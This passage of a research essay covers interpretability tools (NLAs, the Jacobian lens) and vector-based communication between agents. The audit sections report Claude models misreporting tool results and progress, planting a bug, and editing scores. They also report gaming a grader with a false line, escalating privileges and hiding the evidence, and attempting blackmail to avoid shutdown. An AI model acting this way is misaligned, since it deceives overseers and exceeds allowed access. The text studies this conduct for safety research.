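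Šekrst and Geld also propose a partial remedy that uses the NLA. A researcher edits the part of a description that explains what a state does, then runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If both versions produce the same vector, the reconstruction doesn't support the explanation. If the vectors differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The rhyme experiment did this for one plan. The method needs controls because, as the maths test showed, vectors from unrelated problems can produce the same correction.

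Better training might also close the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on information they expected the activations to contain. Scores rose as the NLAs explained more of the variance, although some gains were small. On one classification task, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Most of the negative results come from public NLAs for much smaller models, so they may understate what the method can do.

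However, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and the writing got worse. So more training on reconstruction alone seems unlikely to make the details reliable. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that separate a true account from similar false ones. That might help with facts about the text, because researchers can easily write true and false versions of them. But labels for an agent's unspoken theory are as hard to get here as they were for LatentQA.

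### The variance that descriptions miss

An NLA that explains 60% to 80% of the variance leaves 20% to 40% unexplained. Some of this remainder must have more ordinary causes than thought that can't be put into words. The activation may retain traces of a long text's exact wording, which a description of fewer than 500 tokens can't reproduce. The verbalizer also generates its words partly at random, so two descriptions of the same activation lead to different reconstructions.

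Much of the remainder may also have no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test this directly by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and checking whether the model behaves differently. The result can be hard to interpret, though, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" description, the model's behaviour did not change. They made the same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan, and it consistently produced "mouse".

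Even a small unexplained share of the variance could contain something important. The J-lens directions that carry much of Claude's reasoning account for at most 10% of the variance at a typical position, so an NLA could in principle explain 80% and miss all of them. The reward is also highest for describing whatever accounts for the most variance, so a verbalizer may earn more by describing a text's genre and layout than by reporting an intermediate result that accounts for little. This could explain why Qwen's NLA identified the type of maths problem but barely captured its key number.

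The NLA failed to convey that number and the fact that a hint changed an answer, though both are easy to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot express some other content in language. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when it sees a secret trigger, and it may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. But a person who knows the trigger can state it in a few words, so this too would be a limit of the model and not of language.

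To show that some content cannot be put into words, researchers would have to find a part of the activation that the model uses and that no verbalizer, however well trained, can convey in a text of practical length. Current results are far from showing this. The variance explained was still rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the amount of unexplained variance depends partly on the length of training.

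For Lee's agents, a description that identifies the right state could be enough, even if it explains nothing to a person, as long as the successor has the same weights. A program could run the description through the reconstructor and add the resulting vector to the successor's activations, much as the researchers did with the rhyme. The method would first have to become much better at preserving details, and someone would have to choose which activations to save. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token record would take 5 million tokens, far more than the 10,000 needed to give the successor the record itself.

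## Unspoken reasoning found in audits of deployed models

Before releasing a model, developers usually audit it. They put it in situations where it might deceive someone or do damage, and try to explain anything odd it does. Anthropic's auditors now read activations as well as output, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the Jacobian lens. They check the results by looking for other evidence, which is much stronger in some cases than in others.

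### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, a possible trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and Claude still answered in Russian. In the original message, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". They then searched the descriptions for names of languages in five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The eventual language came up well before Claude wrote in it, while other foreign languages hardly came up.

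The descriptions suggested that Claude had inferred from slight clues that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers untranslated, Claude would have learned to guess an English prompt's original language. The researchers later found such training examples.

This is the best-supported of the audit cases, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA works. They explain well why Claude switched languages, but they don't show that Claude believed anything about the user, since simply expecting Russian text next could produce the same switch.

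### An ignored tool result

In another test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. From the output alone, an auditor couldn't tell whether Claude was hiding the tool's result or had paid little attention to it.

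The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave that answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the NLA, supported this account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't show whether Claude meant to conceal anything. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

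Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a similar case. The word "hiding" appeared in the lens's output as Claude called the tool, before the wrong result came back. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, rather than to a plan.

They also examined four other audit transcripts:

| What Claude did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 ignored search results that an auditor had fabricated, and reported invented research progress instead | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
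| Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 had a second agent approve its action, then used the approval as if a person had given it | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, the word "fake" apparently reflected Claude's suspicion that someone was deceiving it, while in the others Claude was doing the deceiving, and only the transcript shows which meaning applies. For the last three, a careful reader of the transcript would already know that Claude had done something wrong, but the lens adds some evidence that Claude recognised this as it acted. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, likewise reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive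 actions for a user while its internals indicated that it knew they were transgressive.

### Reasoning about a grader

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its output didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions did, and they presented the added line as a way to mislead the grader.

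The false line is some evidence for this reading, because it serves no purpose unless someone checks the script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment with rewards for even numbers shows that an NLA can pick up a model's unspoken information about what will earn a reward. But that experiment used a different model in an artificial task, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was thinking.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe two more cases from Anthropic's audits. During the training of Opus 4.8, NLAs found apparent reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

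### Recognising a test

If a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act after release. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The auditors watch whether Claude blackmails the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and mentioned no suspicion of a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

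Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. For each transcript, they took descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude's response, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any description referred to one.

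By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never said that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), and less than 1% for conversations with actual users.

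The measured rate also rose on all six evaluations the researchers tried when they pushed Claude's activations towards awareness of testing. They then rewrote prompts to look more like ordinary use, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. With these prompts, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

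Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is weaker than the claim that Claude believes it is being tested. One description counted as evidence of awareness called the text "consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Claude openly stated, because Claude's remarks were a small part of a long response and most of the 50 tokens came from elsewhere in it. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude suspects something.

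To avoid having to describe every token, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped reveal that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was making information up, because signs of this appeared throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mostly at the start of the model's turn.

An auditor could also ask Claude afterwards whether the situation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer not to rely on this, because the question might prompt Claude to work out the answer for the first time, or Claude might lie. Those are good reasons to read activations, but they also mean that the NLA results don't show that Claude was unable to report the thought. The thought it left out fits in one short sentence, and Claude sometimes states it without being asked.

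### Suppressing the recognition

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether recognising the blackmail scenario as a test affects what Claude does. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the news of its shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments that suggest a test or fiction, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", at every token in the layers where the J-space operates.

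| | Unedited | Recognition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Claude still declined in the great majority of edited runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. But the experiment is good evidence that recognising the test was one cause of its behaviour, which a description or a list of words can't establish. It is weaker evidence that the recognition was hidden, because Claude voiced its suspicion in most of the unedited runs. The edit also removed the directions for "fake" and "sham", which Claude may need for thinking about dishonesty in general, so it may have weakened more than Claude's recognition of tests.

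Anthropic found a smaller effect in Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of being tested modestly increased some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that Claude may behave worse when it takes a situation to be real, or that checking whether it is in a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also check with real users.

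Such explanations concern what the model would have done otherwise, so a description of an activation is poor evidence for choosing between them. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could tell from NLA descriptions that a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

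Changing the prompt and running the model again is often simpler. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one task, and telling a model that it is being tested may not have the same effect as letting it work that out.

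Anthropic's audits suggest that its models are recognising tests more often. In its newer procedure, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge decides whether the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found this connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can include cases where the model voiced its suspicion, so they don't measure the rate of unspoken awareness. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

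### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can build a model with a hidden objective, so that they know the correct answer in advance, and test whether an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits biases in reward models. It had learned about 52 supposed biases from invented documents, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them.

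The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the trial, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to find that the model's odd habits all came from knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

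The NLA helped the agents a lot, but they still missed the cause in at least 85% of attempts. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, with the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first stage of that data, because a query for "reward model" led them to the invented documents almost at once.

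The Jacobian lens also detected this objective. It showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. It showed neither word in a version of the model without the objective.

A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for a function to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. But similar words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model had been trained on documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. So we can't tell from the words alone whether they reflect an intention to cheat or the effects of reading about it.

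Both models are also easy cases for tools that produce words, because the researchers introduced the behaviour through plain-English documents. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might run automatically, outside the J-space.

### Knowledge that a small model cannot report

NLAs and the Jacobian lens return only words, so audits that rely on them can't rule out thoughts that words can't express. The audits could, however, test whether a model can report what its activations contain, as Bazzani and Mossing did with Qwen3-8B.

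Researchers gave Qwen blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. They then repeated the questions with each text replaced by NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

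This is better evidence of inability than the audits provide, because the researchers asked directly and didn't depend on one wording. It is also close to Lee's example, since guessing someone's native language from their English relies on the same kind of faint cues as recognising an author. But the answer is only the name of a language, and the NLA's descriptions helped Qwen give it. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so at least part of the difficulty was specific to the smaller model.

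## What is gained when models pass on vectors instead of text

If an agent cannot put its best insights into words, a second agent should do better when given the first agent's activations than when given anything the first agent writes. Researchers can test this directly because models can exchange vectors as well as text, and several teams report that vectors work better. Such a result supports Lee's argument only if the text draws on the same source material as the vectors and both methods get similar training and computing power. The receiving model must also use what the vectors contain, since extra vectors might help it for some unrelated reason.

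### Replacing one activation

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) passed a single activation from model A to model B, using a method that needs no training. They ran A on its prompt up to layer 26 and took the activation at the last token. They then ran B on its own prompt up to the same layer, replaced its own last-token activation with A's, and let B finish as usual.

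They first tested it on two games in which only A had the information needed to answer. In one, A reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B has to name the country she is in. In the other, A reads news about three companies, and B has to choose one to invest in. Both agents were copies of the same Llama model, with 3 or 8 billion weights. The table shows how often B was right.

| What B received from A | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Investments, 3B | Investments, 8B |
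|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 39% | 54% |
| A written message | 69% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| One activation | 78% | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| The text of A's prompt | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The activation worked better than A's message but always worse than the original text. A's prompt in the first game was a single short sentence that A could have copied out, so the message lost information that was easy to put into words. The researchers also tried every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on these same two games, and layer 26 was about the best, which gives the activation a small unfair advantage.

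The two methods also used unequal amounts of computation, but this difference favoured text, which used more. Passing the activation took less than a quarter of the computation, because A didn't have to write anything. The experiment is good evidence that vectors let models communicate with little computation.

On seven sets of reasoning questions, passing an activation from the 3B model to the 8B model was compared with having the two models debate in text for two rounds. Passing the activation did better on five sets and tied on one, but on school maths it scored 64% and debate scored 75%. The largest gain was on formal logic, where the score rose from 37% to 47%, reported as a relative increase of 27%. Each set contained only 100 questions.

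Both models saw the same question here, so A had no private information to pass on. On high-school psychology, A (the 3B model) scored 30% alone and B (the 8B model) scored 65%, but B scored 85% after receiving A's activation. A may have contributed something useful, or the replacement may have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how B set out its answer. Researchers can test this by giving B an activation from a different question.

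### Sharing the KV cache

Most newer systems pass on the KV cache, which contains far more than one activation. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins agent A's stored keys and values to agent B's at every layer and renumbers the positions, so that B can use A's work as if it were B's earlier text. This works approximately if both agents have the same weights. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four copies of one model. The first three reason in vectors and add to a cache, and only the fourth writes text.

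Sharing a cache saves time even when text would convey the same information, because the receiver doesn't have to process the same material again. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that three agents processed their prompts about 6.7 times faster this way. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) blended one model's cache into another's and got the first word of the answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than with a single model working alone, but this doesn't show that the cache conveyed more than a text message would have.

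Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran the control with a mismatched message. They measured a receiver's accuracy with the right message, with a message about a different question, and with none, and compared two differences:

system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy alone

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a mismatched one

They applied this to Cache-to-Cache, an earlier system that trains a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Cache-to-Cache raised a small receiver's accuracy on a set of science questions by 15.44 points. The receiver did almost as well when the message was about a different question, so the pairing gain was only 0.42 points. The receiver benefited from the trained network and hardly at all from what the sender computed. Stronger senders also made little difference. The receiver's accuracy varied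 by only 3.5 points across senders whose own accuracy differed by almost 30.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that does depend on the message. The sender writes a draft answer, and a small trained interface passes on the keys and values the sender computed while writing it. The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B sent messages to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model about a sixteenth the size.

| Test | Receiver alone | With the draft as text | With the draft's cache | With another question's cache | Answer taken directly from the draft |
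|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 37% | 72% | 78% | 36% | 75% |
| Easy science | 63% | 94% | 98% | 63% | 98% |
| Hard science | 40% | 85% | 94% | 39% | 93% |
| Science facts | 43% | 81% | 93% | 43% | 93% |
| Chinese exams | 42% | 66% | 75% | 40% | 70% |

The gain depended on the cache's content, since it disappeared entirely when another question's cache was swapped in. Passing the cache also beat sending the same draft as text, by an average of 5.85 points across seven pairs of models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cache preserves information that the text doesn't fully retain.

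The last column suggests that most of the gap instead arose because the tiny receiver often failed to use the answer already written in the draft. Averaged over the five tests in the table, the receiver scored 8.1 points higher with the cache than with the draft, but only 1.9 points higher than someone would have scored by taking the sender's answer directly from the draft. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers trained the interface to make the cache useful but did not train the receiver to read drafts. Part of the interface's training used science questions from the same collections as two of the tests.

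The helpful vectors were those the sender computed while writing its answer. When the researchers passed on only the cache for the question, the pairing gain fell below 0.2 points on both tests they tried. So the vectors did not replace written reasoning, because the sender still had to write its answer first.

In another experiment, each model received only some of the facts needed for a question. The cache beat text by 6.41 points on average, but the text was again the sender's draft answer. The sender could instead have copied out the facts it had read, giving the receiver the same source material. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) similarly reports that its trained cache interface beat text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair, in what it calls the context-unaware setting. Wu and colleagues compared that system's results with different senders and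 found that a larger sender that was 4.48 points more accurate raised the receiver's accuracy by only 0.77 points.

### A failed transfer between Pythia models

Passing on vectors doesn't always help. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M. The map was accurate by the usual measure, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the translated vectors and the larger model's own, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

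The translated vectors still didn't help the larger model. On 396 questions that needed several steps of reasoning, its output contained the right answer 8.8% of the time without transfer. Adding a small amount of the translated vectors gave 9.3%, which is within chance variation. Replacing the model's own activations with the translated vectors gave 0.3%. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but rescaling them raised the score only to 0.8%. Putting the model's own activations back through the same procedure didn't change its accuracy, so the procedure itself didn't cause the drop.

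This agrees with the work on probes, where information that researchers could read from an activation often had no effect when they used it to steer the model. But the experiment is a poor test of vectors against text, because neither helped these small models (a written message gave 8.3%). In the vector tests, the receiver had also read everything the sender had, and the sender was the weaker model. A better sender, or a map trained on whether the receiver answers correctly, might give a different result.

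### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

Latent reasoning applies the same idea within one model. In Coconut (Hao et al., 2024), the model feeds the last layer's activation back into the first layer after each step instead of choosing a token. This removes the limit of about 17 bits per step on the information that returns to the early layers. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, repeat their layers before they write each token. Ramesh and Li describe their method as latent reasoning that one model outsources to another.

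Coconut's early results were mixed. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason either in words or in vectors. On school maths problems, it solved 34% with vectors and 43% with words. On a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, it solved 97% with vectors and 77.5% with words. A vector can hold several options at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one at each step as it does when it writes.

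Researchers could partly decode those vectors. One problem required the product 3 × 3 × 60, and when Hao and colleagues converted the first vector into words, the most likely words included 180 and 9, the two possible results of the first multiplication. In the looped model Ouro, a Jacobian lens fitted to each loop also found meaningful words from the second loop on. In both cases the vectors contained ordinary intermediate results, though this doesn't show that every step is readable. Coconut also learns from written reasoning, which training gradually replaces with vectors, so it may be easier to decode than a model that never learned from written steps.

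A higher score after latent reasoning doesn't prove that the content of the vectors mattered. In the LatentMAS system, agents reason in vectors and pass on the resulting cache. Wu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on hard science questions by 4.86 points over the receiver working alone, but only 0.60 points of that gain depended on receiving the vectors for the right question.

Latent reasoning could become more important to Lee's argument. An agent that reasoned in vectors could work through many steps without writing any of them down, and passing on its work as text could then lose far more than it does now.

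### The Hangman theorem

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case of lost state. A model hosting a game of Hangman has to choose a secret word and then answer the player's guesses. It may choose the word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn, so on the next turn the model sees only the public conversation.

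The paper defines two requirements. An agent is consistent if all its replies follow the rules for one fixed secret word. It keeps the secret if the public conversation still fits at least one other word until the rules give the secret word away. According to the theorem, no agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation can guarantee both.

The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose the board shows _ A _ E, so that "cake" and "maze" are both possible, and the player guesses K. If the secret is "cake", the agent must reveal the K. If the secret is "maze", it must say that there is no K. The public conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's chance of giving each reply is also the same in both, and it can't be certain to reply correctly whichever word is the secret.

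But this assumes that the secret can change while the agent stays the same. An agent that uses "cake" in every game is a counterexample to the theorem as written. It always reveals the K, and all its replies fit one fixed word, so it is consistent. The board also fits other words until the end of the game, so the agent keeps the secret. It therefore meets both definitions, even though its replies depend only on the public conversation.

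The agent could vary the word between games by applying a fixed rule to the player's opening message, with each opening giving a different word. It would apply the rule again on every turn and arrive at the same word. A language model's weights could contain such a rule, and a player who didn't know it could not work out the word.

The proof does hold for a secret that the public conversation and the agent's fixed rules don't determine, such as a word the agent draws at random in reasoning that is then discarded. Without somewhere to store the word, the agent can't recover it. The same is true of a word that someone gives the agent in private and then removes from its context.

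Baldelli and colleagues also tested whether models stick to one secret word in practice. They made several copies of the conversation partway through a game. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board. A model that had settled on a secret should answer yes only to the word it revealed. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, which suggests that they don't use the kind of fixed rule that would get around the theorem.

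The agents became consistent again once they had a private memory, which they update on each turn and the program puts back into the prompt. Without that memory, a model playing Hangman loses its state, but one word in a private file is enough to prevent this, so the game is not evidence that text can't hold what the agent needs to remember.

### Traits that text passes on without stating them

Text can also carry information that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference, generate number sequences, code or reasoning on unrelated subjects. According to Zhang and Xin, Cloud's team then removed every reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on what remained. The student still acquired the trait. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning, occurs mainly when the teacher and student started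 from the same model or from closely matched ones.

Lee's argument assumes that an agent can't use a file to pass on knowledge it can't state. Subliminal learning is a partial counterexample, because the files passed on something that wasn't stated in them. The transfer worked because the student had nearly the same weights as the teacher.

However, the student had to train on the text, whereas an agent that takes over a task normally just reads its predecessor's notes. The student also picked up a general disposition. A theory about why one experiment failed is much more specific and may not spread in the same way. The result is a warning for people who supervise AI systems by reading their output, since a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with the number sequences.

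### Compressed caches and written summaries

When an agent's context window fills up, its program could keep a shortened KV cache instead of a written summary. In principle, this would preserve some of what the model has computed from the text as well as the facts in it.

O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026), in *Still*, trained a small network for each layer that turns a long cache into a much shorter one in a single pass. They tested it with questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, compressing the cache by a factor of 8 to 200. Only their method stayed accurate across the whole range. Summaries that the model wrote preserved some of the relevant content but lost more. On texts of 256,000 tokens compressed by a factor of 100, however, accuracy fell to 40.7%, from 55% with the full text. Accuracy with no text was 22%, so the short cache kept a little over half the benefit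 of reading the document.

This comparison also favours the cache. The researchers, who work at the AI hosting company Baseten, trained their network on about 120,000 questions so that answers from the short cache would match answers from the full one. The model that wrote the summaries had no such training, only a prompt. The comparison would be fairer if that model were trained on whether its summaries led to the right answers.

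The usual practice of giving vectors and text the same token budget also hides a large difference in size. *Cartridges++* (2026), for example, compares a compressed cache with a summary written under the same token budget. But each position in the cache contains a key and a value for every layer, so it takes up far more memory than a token of text. Even a cache compressed 200-fold usually needs more storage than the original document. Compression saves memory while the model is running and avoids processing the document again, but an agent that only needed to preserve the information could keep the text.

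Documents are easier to compress than an agent's own work, because what the agent will need later isn't known in advance. In *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) compressed the cache for each completed turn of a search agent's work to 20% of its size. Compressing a turn immediately gave poor results. When they waited one more turn and kept the entries the model had used in the meantime, two larger models answered about as many questions correctly as they did with the full cache. Qwen3.5-27B answered 52% correctly, compared with 52.5% without compression.

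The agents partly made up for the lost information by searching again. Qwen3.5-27B took 31 turns on average instead of 18. In a separate analysis, 21.3% of search queries nearly repeated an earlier one when the researchers compressed the cache immediately, compared with 11.7% without compression. So compressing a cache, like writing a summary, requires choosing what to keep before knowing what will matter. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) treats both as versions of one problem, how to lose as little information as possible for a given amount of storage.

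Compressed caches can also lose instructions. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that heavy compression can silently disable the safety rules in a system prompt. Unlike a written summary, a compressed cache can't be read to check whether a rule is still there. The survey also notes that anyone can use text summaries with a commercial model, while methods that compress the cache need access to the model itself.

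### Agents that continue from text alone

If agents lost valuable insight when they passed on their work as text, they should do worse the more often they have to continue from a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using tasks that last for hours, such as reproducing the results of a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. They varied how much text an agent could accumulate before it had to summarise its work and continue from the summary.

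GPT-5.4 did about as well when it had to summarize at least 15 times per run, on average, as when it did so twice or less. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't sensitive to the limit either. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the most frequent summaries. The researchers used only three papers and ran each setting twice, so they could easily have missed small effects.

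They also saved the agent's complete history to a file before each summary and told it where to find the file. This should have helped if the summaries had left out important details and the agent had gone back to look for them. No model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. Deleting the agent's earlier written reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't affect Opus 4.6. So at least for GPT-5.4, the written reasoning contained something the summary depended on.

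The clearest losses were rules. The task of rebuilding a program came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Each of these rules and instructions would fit in a sentence, like the instruction that Lee's email user gave her agent.

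Salle and colleagues explain that the scores held up so well because the goal of each task is fixed and the agent's progress is in its files, so the agent can recover most of what a summary omits. These tasks are therefore a lenient test of Lee's argument. He forecasts that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years, but he is referring to original insight, and an agent that reproduces a published paper starts with the result it is supposed to find.

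Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, shortened an agent's context by deleting parts of it instead of summarizing the whole session. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the context grows beyond 80,000 tokens, a program deletes the oldest completed actions first, because their results are already in the files. For explorations, it deletes the written reasoning first, and if it has to remove the rest, it leaves a short description. GPT-5.4 worked through 89 programming tasks this way in a single session of 80 million tokens. It scored 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own fresh session.

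This shows that an agent can keep working for a very long time when only text carries over from its earlier work. But the 89 tasks were independent, so the agent didn't need to remember anything from one to the next. It also didn't improve with practice. If it had developed a feel for such tasks, the single long session should have scored higher than the fresh ones. Either the tasks had too little in common, the program deleted whatever the agent had learned, or the agent learned little that was useful. The last possibility would support Lee's premise that models pick up few new patterns while working, but it would also mean that little is lost in a handoff.

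Semenov and Dorofeev also tried a few sequences of tasks that did depend on one another. In the longest one, GPT-5.4 added a function to the Linux kernel and then had to make its output available in another part of the system. An ordinary summary after the first task described what the function did but left out the data structures, helper functions and registration patterns needed to connect it. The agent with the summary had to explore the code again to find these details, while the agent with labelled records still had them in its context. Both completed the connection. In this single case, the handoff lost part of an agent's understanding, but the missing details were all written down in the code.
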